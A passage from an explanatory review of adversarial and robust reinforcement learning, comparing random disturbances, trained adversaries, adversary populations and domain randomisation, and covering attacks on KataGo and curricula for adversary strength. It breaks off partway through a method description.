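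### Whether recent experiments show the same pattern

In the driving results, a trained adversary did more damage in tests than random disturbance, and recent experiments consistently show the same result. Training against an adversary also produced a more robust policy than training with random disturbance, but newer results on this are mixed.

*Robust Gymnasium* lets researchers apply random or adversarial disturbances throughout training or only during testing, and rates the random ones as easy and the adversarial ones as hard. In one experiment, a large language model (LLM) attacked an Ant policy learning with PPO. The LLM received the policy's current state and reward, and returned false observations within set limits. These lowered the policy's return more than random noise drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8, even though that noise was always positive and so did not cancel out over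 time as ordinary noise does. The benchmark's published experiments do not compare policies trained with random noise against policies trained with an adversary, so they support only the claim that adversarial disturbances do more harm than random ones.

#### Mixed results for disturbed actions

Nie and colleagues made the comparison with at least ten training runs per method. For adversarial training, they used the two versions of action interference from Tessler and colleagues and reported whichever did better in each test. They also tested a method of their own, which has no separate adversary. It trains a second set of value estimates on the assumption that the most harmful permitted disturbance δ will follow at every later step:

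$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{|\delta| \le \varepsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a' + \delta)\Big]$$

The policy then learns to score well on both the ordinary estimates and these pessimistic ones. Each cell in the table gives the return under random disturbance, followed by the return under the strongest attack.

| Training | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
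| No disturbance | 5,447 / 719 | 8,985 / 2,941 | 2,145 / 621 | 3,925 / 740 |
| Random noise | 4,766 / 2,130 | 10,485 / 2,902 | 2,814 / 778 | 3,790 / 1,064 |
| Trained adversary | 439 / 56 | 1,390 / 676 | 2,830 / 806 | 2,571 / 1,070 |
| Pessimistic estimates | 5,793 / 2,853 | 11,036 / 3,228 | 3,433 / 914 | 4,713 / 1,172 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, adversarial training and random noise gave almost the same return under the strongest attack. On Ant and HalfCheetah, adversarial training did much worse than random noise in both tests. Without any disturbance, it scored only 705 on Ant and 1,461 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,548 and 9,745 for ordinary training. These adversarially trained policies had not learned to run well in the first place, so the results are better evidence of how adversarial training can fail than of the value of facing an adversary.

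When adversarial training worked, it could still outperform training with random noise. Under the attack that assumes no further disturbances, hoppers trained against the adversary scored 2,381, compared with 1,149 for those trained with random noise. On Walker2d, however, training with random noise led to the higher score, 3,189 compared with 2,389.

Training with random noise was not reliable either. With PPO instead of TD3, it lowered Walker2d's return under the strongest attack from 1,319 to 899. With TD3, the pessimistic estimates gave the highest return in all eight cells, including those for random disturbance, so preparing for the worst case need not make a policy worse under ordinary noise. The heavy losses came from one way of preparing for the worst case, which is to train two policies against each other.

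#### A clearer advantage in flight

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for the adversary. A simulated 4.9 kg aircraft has to follow a looping path in wind. During training, either random perturbations or an adversary changed the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and torques. The same limits applied to both on the size of the changes and how fast they could vary.

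The researchers trained four policies of each kind and tested each policy in 1,000 flights against an adversary trained against a different controller, so none of the policies had trained against it. The table shows averages over the four policies of each kind.

| Training | Iterations | Mean distance from path | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
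| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

The adversary-trained policies were the worst after 100 iterations but the best after 500. Marquis and colleagues suggest that training had not converged after 100 iterations because the protagonist had to learn to fly while the adversary was also learning. Among the policies trained for 500 iterations, each of the four trained against the adversary had a smaller average error than any of the four trained with random changes.

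Each iteration of adversarial training also uses extra simulated flights to train the adversary. The extra flights probably do not explain the result, since the policies trained with random changes followed the path no better after 500 iterations than after 100.

This comparison did not include a test with random changes, but Marquis and colleagues ran one on another policy, trained against an adversary for 1,000 iterations. It strayed from the path by an average of 2.29 m under random changes and 2.77 m under adversarial ones. For a conventional controller, the averages were 4.98 m and 5.96 m. Both strayed about a fifth farther under the trained adversary than under random changes, a much smaller gap than in the tests by Nie and colleagues. The experiment does not show which kind of training is better for ordinary variation, because it did not include a policy trained with random changes.

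#### Better under strong disturbances, worse under mild ones

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues found signs of a trade-off in a simulated lunar landing. They trained a policy without disturbance and then with random disturbances of increasing size. An adversary within the same limits could still make this policy land much less accurately. The adversary controlled an outside force, engine misalignment and the loss of engine efficiency. It could change each only gradually, so its disturbances were correlated in time, unlike independent random draws.

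The researchers continued training against this adversary, then tested the policies at set levels of disturbance, with random directions in each episode. The adversary-trained policy did better at high levels but was somewhat less precise at low ones. In the driving experiments, adversarial training similarly worsened performance in undisturbed conditions. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and suggest mixing undisturbed, random and adversarial episodes so that the policy does not specialise in one kind of disturbance.

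Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, come closest to the experiment missing from the original RARL study. They trained policies to balance a pole on a cart while either a random force or a RARL adversary pushed on the same part of the pole. They also used a double pole, in which a second pole is hinged to the top of the first, and trained 20 policies per method for each task. The random force was drawn anew at every step, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3.

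Policies trained with random forces did better than the RARL policies on the double pole when a constant force of up to 2 units pushed on the pole, but RARL did better at forces of 4 and 6. A likely reason is that random forces mostly cancel out, so they give little practice in resisting a strong, steady push, while an adversary can keep pushing the same way.

With the single pole, RARL did better than random training. Its average cost, where lower is better, was 0.59 compared with 1.45 without any force, and 28.48 compared with 41.01 at a force of 6, the strongest. But ordinary training without disturbances did almost as well as RARL, with costs of 0.61 and 28.76, so the adversary added almost nothing and the random force made performance worse.

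The random force may have been too strong here. It exceeded the adversary's limit about 40% of the time for the single pole, where the limit was 2.5 units, but only about 10% of the time for the double pole, where the limit was 5. Lee and Lee also tested with constant forces instead of adversaries, so their experiment compares random with adversarial training but not random with adversarial tests.

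#### Robustness to one kind of disturbance without the other

Several other studies tested policies under both random and adversarial disturbances. *Keep on Going* (2025) set the same limits on both. Random disturbance no longer affected humanoid robots trained against an adversary, but a trained attacker could still defeat robots trained with random disturbance. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) tested policies that had learned to act similarly on similar observations. These policies did slightly worse than ordinary ones when there was no noise and slightly better when there was. Adversarial noise was generally stronger than random noise.

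*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* reports a case in which robustness to attacks did not carry over well to random noise. Noise in the observations sometimes changed the actions of a driving policy trained with DARRL, an earlier robust method, by more than 0.2, while all changes stayed within 0.15 under the paper's own method. Such changes may only make the ride less comfortable, and they do not contradict the equilibrium guarantee, which limits how much return a policy can lose but not how much its actions can vary.

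Running more episodes makes the result of a random test more precise, but the result of a test with a trained attacker depends on how well the attacker has learned. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that, for attacks on observations, the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy often produce a weak one against another. They therefore trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, compared with the 30 to 200 that earlier studies typically used. A policy that withstands a few attackers may do so only because their training settings were poor, so the score of −0.1 under attack in the driving study could have been lower against a better-trained attacker.

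## Whether robustness carries over to new adversaries and changed physics

A policy that does well against the adversary it trained with may have learned to counter only that adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. When the wind stops, the robot keeps leaning and may fall over.

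Some invented returns show what the robot should learn instead:

| Posture | Wind from the north | Wind from the south | No wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning north | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Leaning south | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Upright, feet apart | 7 | 7 | 8 |

A robot in a constant north wind earns the most by leaning north. But if a coin toss before each episode decides where the wind comes from, leaning either way earns 5 on average and standing upright earns 7. Standing upright is also the max-min choice, because its worst result is 7, compared with 0 for leaning. An adversary that always blows from the north gives the robot no incentive to learn to stand upright.

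In game theory, a player with a pure strategy follows one fixed policy, while a player with a mixed strategy picks one of several policies at random. Tossing a coin before each episode to choose a steady north wind or a steady south wind is a mixed strategy. The usual RL adversary cannot do this, because it draws a new force at every step from a bell curve whose mean and spread its network outputs. If the spread is small, the wind is predictable, and if it is large, the gusts from the two sides mostly cancel out.

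### Training against several adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy is an adversary population. Several adversaries start with different random weights, and one of them, drawn at random, plays each episode from beginning to end. Each adversary learns only from its own episodes, while the protagonist learns from all of them. With n adversaries ν₁ to νₙ, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \, \min_{\nu_i} J(\pi, \nu_i)$$

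Suppose there are two adversaries and the robot has learned to lean north. The second adversary can do more harm by blowing from the south. Once it does, the robot faces both winds equally often and earns more reward by standing upright.

If every adversary found the most damaging policy, all n terms would be equal, and the objective would be the same as with a single adversary. So any benefit must come from how the policies learn. The method does not reward the adversaries for differing from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and the randomness of training to produce different attacks.

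The experiments used PPO on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, with ten seeds for each method and populations of one, three and five adversaries. The adversaries used a variant of noisy action interference, adding up to 0.25 in either direction to motor commands that range from −1 to 1. Unlike in the original version, the combined command can exceed the protagonist's limit, so the protagonist cannot cancel the interference by always pushing as hard as it can. All policies learned after each batch of episodes, instead of taking turns as in RARL. The total number of steps was the same for every population size, so each of five adversaries trained for only a fifth as many steps as a single adversary.

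#### The swap test

A protagonist may score well against its own adversary only because that adversary is weak. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore tested the protagonist from each training run against adversaries from the other runs. These adversaries had the same powers as the ones it had trained against, so a true max-min policy would have been robust to them too.

Protagonists trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other seeds. Protagonists trained against three did about as well against unfamiliar adversaries as against their own. The adversaries in a population may have been weaker because each had less practice, which could explain part of this difference. The three-adversary scores are also averages over all three opponents from a seed, which could hide one very damaging opponent. To find out whether the protagonists had become more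 robust, Vinitsky and colleagues also tested them without any adversary, in bodies with changed physics.

### Changed physics and domain randomisation

The standard way to prepare a policy for changed physics is domain randomisation, in which each training episode takes place in a simulator with randomly drawn parameters, such as mass and friction. If ξ stands for these parameters and P for the distribution they come from, the objective is

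$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\,[\,J(\pi; \xi)\,]$$

Because this is an average rather than a worst case, a policy can score well even if it fails in a few of the simulated conditions.

For the comparison, Vinitsky and colleagues trained policies with random torso mass and random friction. On Hopper, both varied between 0.7 and 1.3 times their normal values. On HalfCheetah and Ant, mass varied between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal and friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times normal. They chose every method's training settings using validation tests with the same ranges. The final tests were eight new combinations in which some parts of the body had the highest friction in the range and the others the lowest. The table shows average returns in these tests.

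| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

Training against a single adversary nearly doubled the return on Hopper but made almost no difference on HalfCheetah. In the validation tests, a single adversary slightly lowered Hopper's return, from 1,182 to 1,094, while three adversaries raised it to 2,039. The population of adversaries was clearly better than a single one on Hopper and somewhat better on HalfCheetah. On Ant, three adversaries improved on one by only 2%, and five did no better than one.

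Domain randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant, as expected, since it trained policies directly on changes in mass and friction, which an adversary that only alters motor commands can't fully imitate. More impressively, policies trained against three of the adversaries came within about 2% of it on Hopper with no information about which parameters would change.

#### A badly chosen range

On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation did much worse than no randomisation. It scored 3,864 to ordinary PPO's 5,659 even in the validation tests, which used exactly the conditions it had trained on. The policy had learned to run well on very slippery floors but did badly on the others.

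An average-case objective can lead a policy to neglect some conditions, but only if this raises the average. Here the average was lower, and ordinary PPO had found a better policy while training only at normal friction, which was outside the range. The learning process must therefore have got stuck. Vinitsky and colleagues also attribute the failure partly to learning difficulties of this kind. When they changed the friction range to 0.5–1.5 times normal, domain randomisation became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too.

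*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) also found that wider randomisation ranges can make learning harder. Policies trained with narrow ranges often did better than policies trained without randomisation, but widening the ranges further could reduce the gain. The wider ranges did not consistently produce better policies, even in tests with physics that only they covered. One way to address this is automatic domain randomisation, which starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves (*What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, 2026).

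Training against an adversary doesn't require a list of parameters to vary and their ranges, which is an advantage when nobody knows what will change. But someone still has to decide where the adversary can interfere and how strongly.

#### Why the results differ from RARL's

Pinto and colleagues had found that a single adversary made policies more robust to changed mass and friction. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that their results differ because the adversaries acted in different places. RARL's adversaries pushed on hand-picked body parts, such as the feet, while Vinitsky's could only alter the motor commands. A push on the foot resembles a change in friction more closely than a change in motor torque does. This explanation remains a conjecture, because the two studies also used different RL algorithms and update schedules.

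It is also unclear why several adversaries help. Together they may come closer to a mixed strategy, as in the wind example, or a larger group may be more likely to contain one strong adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving a single adversary a random number as an extra input, which could help settle the question. If the number stayed the same for a whole episode, the adversary could learn to blow from the north when it is high and from the south when it is low. If this worked as well as using several adversaries, the mixed strategy would be the more likely explanation.

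On Hopper, adding adversaries raised the return in the final tests only up to three adversaries. Beyond that, the return roughly declined, in experiments with up to eleven. A likely reason is that each adversary in a larger population gets less practice, so the protagonist spends more of its time beating poorly trained opponents. The protagonists also had almost no memory, since they observed only the current state and their own last action. A protagonist with more memory might work out during an episode which adversary it is facing and adapt.

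### Recent comparisons with domain randomisation

In Lee and Lee's 2026 experiments with poles on a cart, each kind of training prepared the policy at best for its own kind of disturbance. The experiments compared domain randomisation, random forces and RARL. For the single pole, domain randomisation varied the masses of the cart and pole during training, over ranges that included all the test masses. In the hardest combination of masses, its average cost was 11.78, compared with 19.40 for ordinary training and 21.85 for RARL, so training against forces showed no sign of helping with changed masses. Under the strongest constant force, domain randomisation had the highest cost of all the methods, 53.59, while ordinary training and RARL both stayed below 29.

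On the double pole, however, training against forces did carry over to changed physics. Lee and Lee also tested their own adversary there, which gains from a larger force only if the damage grows faster than the square of the force. Policies trained against it had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of masses, even though the masses never changed during their training. In those eight, they did better even than policies trained with domain randomisation, which had practised on the same masses.

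However, the advantage over random forces could be due to chance, given how much results varied across the 20 seeds. Averaged over all nine combinations, the cost was 0.89 with Lee and Lee's adversary and 1.28 with random forces. In the ninth combination, with a heavy upper pole on a light lower one, policies trained against either force adversary did badly. The cost was 6.17 with Lee and Lee's adversary and 6.75 with RARL, compared with 1.65 for policies trained against an adversary that sometimes replaced the protagonist's action.

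Chen and colleagues' benchmark compares more methods on more tasks. In its tests with one kind of disturbance at a time, SAC with domain randomisation did best when the physics changed and when actions were delayed, although it had not trained with delays. The version of ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty did best when observations or actions were disturbed, although its adversary had falsified only observations. The disturbance a method is designed to handle therefore does not fully predict which ones it will handle best.

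The comparison does not show whether domain randomisation is itself better than RARL, because RARL used PPO or TRPO as its base algorithm, and algorithms like SAC generally scored higher on the walking tasks. On those tasks, domain randomisation varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10% in either direction during training, while the tests varied them by up to 40%. Domain randomisation's lead under changed physics therefore extended beyond the training range, but an unknown part of that lead is due to SAC.

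Real changes also tend to happen at the same time. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online method, the same version of ATLA, on a hopper with changed friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy motors and delayed actions all at once. The method's score fell to less than half its undisturbed level, lower than under any one of these kinds of disturbance alone.

### Adversaries that can see inside the protagonist

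If larger populations stop helping because each adversary gets too little practice, adversaries that learn faster could be useful. *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman) speeds up the adversary's learning by giving it access to the protagonist's network. At each step, the adversary can observe the probabilities of the protagonist's possible actions, the protagonist's estimate of the state's value, and the activations in one layer of the network. The action probabilities indicate what the protagonist is about to do. The value estimate helps the adversary learn its own, because in a zero-sum game the adversary's value is roughly the negative of the protagonist's.

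Casper and colleagues first tried this as an attack in a simulated football game. They trained 20 target policies for 50 million steps each, then froze them and trained adversaries to beat them. Adversaries that could see the target's activations did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary ones did after 50 million, and kept improving.

Casper and colleagues then used adversaries with inside information to train policies on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each protagonist faced three adversaries, one drawn at random for each episode, which disturbed its actions and could observe its chosen action and its activations. The finished policies were tested without an adversary on 64 combinations of mass and friction. They report that the adversaries with inside information made the protagonists more robust to changed physics than ordinary adversaries did. In undisturbed tests the methods were roughly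 equal, though ordinary RL seemed to do best on HalfCheetah. They trained 40 policies per method but kept only the 20 with the best final performance, so the results do not reflect how often each method fails. This matters less for a user who also trains several policies and keeps the best.

Giving the adversary access to the robot's activations is realistic in training, because the developers control both networks. The adversary is not part of the finished system, so it does not matter that real disturbances, such as gusts of wind, do not depend on those activations.

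### Training a new attacker after the defence

The swap test uses adversaries that trained against other protagonists. An attacker that trains against the finished policy is a harder test because it can look for the weaknesses that remain.

Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, describes attackers that play against victim policies in games between two simulated humanoids. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line. The victims had learned by self-play, against copies of themselves or similar opponents. The attackers could only move their own bodies and could not directly alter the victims' observations or motors. With less than 3% as much training as the victims, the attackers reliably beat most of them.

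In the running game, the attacker never stood up or touched the runner. It lay on the ground and moved its limbs in a way that made the runner's policy choose bad actions. To confirm this, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, false position for its opponent. This "blind" runner won less often against normal opponents but far more often against the attacker. The attack therefore worked through the runner's observations, much like an attack that falsifies them, except that these observations were accurate.

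They then trained the victim for another 20 million steps, with half of the episodes against the attacker and half against a normal opponent. The victim learned to withstand this attacker and became only slightly worse against normal opponents. But when they repeated the attack on the retrained victim, a new attacker beat it by tripping it up. The defence still helped, because the new attacker had to interfere physically, which the first had not needed to do.

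#### Attackers that explore

Whether a policy passes this kind of test depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. An ordinary adversary gets no reward for visiting a state merely because it is unfamiliar, so it can miss weaknesses. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave attackers an extra reward for exploring, for example by reaching many different states or behaving differently from their own earlier versions.

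The attackers falsified observations within a small limit. The victims included policies trained with ATLA and with WocaR, a more recent robust training method. A two-legged walker trained with WocaR had learned to keep its body low. The earlier learned attack of Zhang and colleagues did not make it fall or slow down, but an exploring attacker made it lean forward until it fell. Across four walking tasks, the new attackers lowered the performance of WocaR policies by 34–54%.

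Zheng and colleagues also found that a defence that stopped an attacker trained with one kind of exploration reward could fail against an attacker trained with another. Robustness to a single strong attacker is therefore weak evidence of robustness to others. In the running game, the exploring attacker learned to intercept the runner instead of lying on the ground, and it succeeded in 83.91% of games.

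### Repeated defences in Go

Researchers have tested defences against new attackers most thoroughly in Go. Wang and colleagues first trained an adversary that tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, meaning without looking ahead. They blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, but when they trained again, the new adversary learned to capture a large ring of stones instead. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move.

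Training on ring positions protected KataGo against the original adversary but not against a retrained one. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo's May 2023 version beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against the same version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The table shows how often the attackers won.

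| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
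| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human once it examines 64 positions per move.

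#### More positions from known attacks

The "gift" attack was entirely new. The attacker set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the latest ring attack to the training games. But the newest version that Tseng and colleagues tested, from May 2024, examined 65,536 positions per move and still lost more than half of its games to another ring attacker.

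#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence resembles RARL more closely. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the frozen attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget ordinary play. It also kept learning from the games of all earlier rounds, so in effect it faced a growing population of attackers.

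After each round, KataGo, searching 256 positions per move, beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95% of games. By the end, it could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But the ninth attacker, trained after KataGo's last round, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker, starting from a much earlier version that had not yet learned the ring attack. It learned its own form of the attack, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo. It won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Before any defence, the original adversary's success had carried over easily to deeper search, so the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat.

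KataGo learned to handle each variant of the ring attack after practising against it but still lost to the next. The variants differed in the size of the ring and in the stones inside it, and people who know the basic idea can defend against all of them about equally well. Over the nine rounds, training new attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers could find new attacks with less computing power.

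#### A different type of network

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. After they adapted the ring attacker to the new program, the program lost 78% of games while searching 65,536 positions per move. Even without adaptation, the original adversary, which human amateurs can beat, won 2.5% of games against the program searching 512 positions per move.

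Convolutional networks are therefore not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is more likely. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent that evaluates positions the same way, so neither side has an incentive to attack a ring that both wrongly evaluate as safe.

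## How strong the adversary should be and what it should be rewarded for

A weak adversary leaves the protagonist in states it already handles, so the protagonist learns nothing new, while an overpowering one can make the task impossible. Both extremes are possible in the noisy version of action interference, where the body carries out a mixture of the two players' actions and α is the adversary's share. With α = 0, the adversary has no effect. With α = 0.5, an adversary that can predict the protagonist's action can cancel it by choosing the opposite one. The motor then stays still whatever the protagonist does, so every policy earns the same return and the protagonist has no signal to learn from.

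A strong adversary can also make the protagonist overly cautious. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a grid with one rewarding goal and several squares that end the episode with a reward of −1. If the adversary can interfere strongly with every move, the max-min policy avoids the path to the goal.

The right strength also changes as the protagonist improves. The driving study by Pan and colleagues allowed for this by leaving the adversary out for the first 550,000 steps. Later methods adjust the strength more finely or change what the adversary is rewarded for.

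### Raising the strength during training

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, begin with an adversary that acts at random and gradually make it choose more carefully. Their method, quantal adversarial RL (QARL), leaves the limit on force unchanged. It gives the adversary a bonus for randomness, weighted by a temperature τ. Against a given protagonist, the adversary's best policy is then

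$$\nu(b \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(-Q(s,b)/\tau\big)$$

where Q(s, b) is the return that the protagonist can expect after the adversary's action b. Suppose one push leaves the protagonist with an expected return of 2 and another leaves it with 8. At τ = 100, the adversary picks the more harmful push 51.5% of the time. At τ = 3 it does so 88% of the time, and at τ = 1 more than 99% of the time. A very high temperature therefore amounts to random perturbation, while a temperature near zero gives RARL's adversary.

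Lowering the temperature on a fixed schedule could overwhelm a protagonist that learns slowly. QARL instead draws temperatures from a distribution and shifts it towards zero in small steps, as long as the protagonist's expected return stays above a set floor. In one hopping task, the floor was a return of 5, below which Reddi and colleagues regard any policy as catastrophically poor.

The QARL paper compares its method with RARL and two other schedules on 15 MuJoCo tasks, using adversaries with deliberately strong forces. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) raises the adversary's strength at a steady rate. The other schedule, Force Curriculum, raises the force limit whenever the protagonist is doing well enough. The table shows the average change relative to SAC trained without an adversary.

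| Training | Against a new adversary trained to beat the finished policy | With changed physics and no adversary |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

RARL did worse than SAC even when tested against an adversary, although SAC had trained without one. Reddi and colleagues attribute such results to adversarial forces strong enough to hinder learning. RARL did especially badly in a task where the protagonist is rewarded only if it swings up a pole, because the adversary could easily prevent this.

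The poor results of CAT and Force Curriculum suggest that gradually increasing the adversary's strength is not enough alone. QARL may do better because its early adversary already pushes hard, though at random. The protagonist can then adapt to hard pushes before they are well aimed, whereas an adversary with a very low force limit hardly disturbs it.

In another test, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal while an adversary blew wind at it from the side. RARL's policy failed, but QARL's policy learned to anchor one leg to the ground and use the others to move forward. It withstood wind four times as strong as in training, while the Force Curriculum policy did so only some of the time.

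#### A different strength in each state

QARL does not distinguish between states where a push is harmless and states where it is disastrous, but *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024) lets the adversary's strength depend on the state. The robot learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, then uses it to plan its actions. The adversary is rewarded when the model predicts badly, rather than when the robot earns little reward, as in RARL.

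LiRA trains two versions of the model, only one of which is told the disturbance d. It compares the probabilities that they gave to what actually happened, and sets a tolerance ρ for the difference:

$$\ln p(s', r \mid s, a, d) - \ln p(s', r \mid s, a) \;\le\; \rho$$

Kobayashi used ρ = 1.5 in simulation, which means that knowing the disturbance should make the outcome at most about 4.5 times as probable. If the ratio is higher, the disturbance is too hard to handle without seeing it, and LiRA pulls the adversary back towards ordinary noise. If the ratio is lower, LiRA lets the adversary become more aggressive.

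Kobayashi first tested this on a simulated worm, with an adversary that moved two, three or four joints in its tail. Under LiRA, the adversary's strength settled at a lower level when more joints were disturbed. Worms trained against a full-strength adversary did about equally well at every level of disturbance, but never very well. Worms trained with ordinary noise did well under small disturbances but much worse under large ones. LiRA had the best average on a score that combined performance and consistency across disturbance levels, although the results varied widely between runs.

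The second test used a real four-legged robot, which too strong an adversary can damage. During debugging, one excessive disturbance tipped the robot over and broke its frame. LiRA kept the disturbances close to ordinary noise for about the first 40 minutes of data collection. At that point, the robot still tried to stay in place against a force roughly equal to its own weight, and lost its balance. After 80 minutes, which included stronger disturbances, it had learned to walk in the direction of the force.

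Even then, LiRA kept the adversary weak in one group of states, where Kobayashi thinks the robot was already off balance. This protects the robot but limits its practice in the low-value states from which recovery is hardest. When training continued to 120 minutes, the disturbances grew, the robot failed more often, and LiRA was too slow to weaken the disturbances again.

### Keeping part of the return achievable

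LiRA's tolerance concerns how predictable the next moment is, and a perfectly predictable push can still send a robot over a cliff. Schott and colleagues instead limit how much of the return an attack may put out of reach. For each state s and action a, they consider the best return possible without an attack, Q_nominal, and the best return possible against the strongest permitted attack, Q_worst. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving if the best return possible against it, Q_ξ, satisfies

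$$Q_\xi(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{nominal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

for every state and action. This α is unrelated to the ones in CVaR and action interference. If the best possible return is 100 without an attack and 20 against the strongest one, α = 0.6 means that at least 68 must remain achievable. With α = 0 the adversary may use any permitted attack, and with α = 1 it may use only attacks that a well-adapted policy could fully overcome.

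All three returns assume a policy that has adapted to the conditions, so the rule allows attacks that the current protagonist has not learned to handle. An attack may reduce the protagonist's return to 10, provided that a better policy could still earn 68. The rule excludes attacks under which even an adapted policy would earn too little.

#### The narrow bridge

Schott and colleagues illustrate the need for this rule with a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can recover from a large disturbance because many nearby positions lead to similar outcomes, but the same disturbance on the bridge may make crossing impossible, however long the agent trains.

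In an invented example, the only route to a reward of 100 crosses the bridge, and the strongest attack reduces the achievable return to 0. With α = 0.6, the adversary must leave a return of at least 60 achievable. The table shows the best return still achievable after a push of each size, if all later pushes follow the rule.

| Size of push | On open ground | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 | 65 |
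| Medium | 69 | 40 |
| Large | 67 | 5 |

The adversary may push hard on open ground but only lightly on the bridge. A single fixed strength would be either too weak on open ground or too strong on the bridge.

If there is another route, a robust policy may do better to avoid the bridge. Suppose the bridge route earns 100 without an attack and 10 against the strongest one, while a detour earns 90 and 50. When the adversary reduces the achievable return close to the permitted minimum, each route is worth about

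$$\alpha\,Q_{\text{nominal}} + (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{worst}}$$

With α = 0.6, the bridge is worth 64 and the detour 74, so the agent learns to take the detour. With α = 0.9, the bridge is worth 91 and the detour 86, so it learns to cross the bridge. So α determines how much ordinary return the agent should give up for safety.

The range of permitted attacks also affects which route the agent chooses. If the strongest attack could destroy all reward on every route, Q_worst would be equally low everywhere, and the agent would prefer whichever route is best without an attack. It could still learn to recover from disturbances along the way, but it would have no reason to choose a safer route. In the grid that made the max-min policy too cautious, α = 0.3 was enough for the agent to reach the goal.

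#### How the critic sets the size of the attack

The exact rule requires the best policy against each attack, which nobody knows in a large task. Schott and colleagues replace that policy with a copy of the protagonist that lags slightly behind in training. A critic network estimates this copy's return if the next attack has size η and later attacks follow the rule. Another network estimates the copy's return with no attacks and with constant attacks of the largest normal size, and these two estimates are the ends of the gap.

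At each step, the method does the following:

1. Use a separate attack method to choose the direction of the disturbance. The main one calculates which small change in the observation would make the protagonist choose the action with the lowest estimated value.
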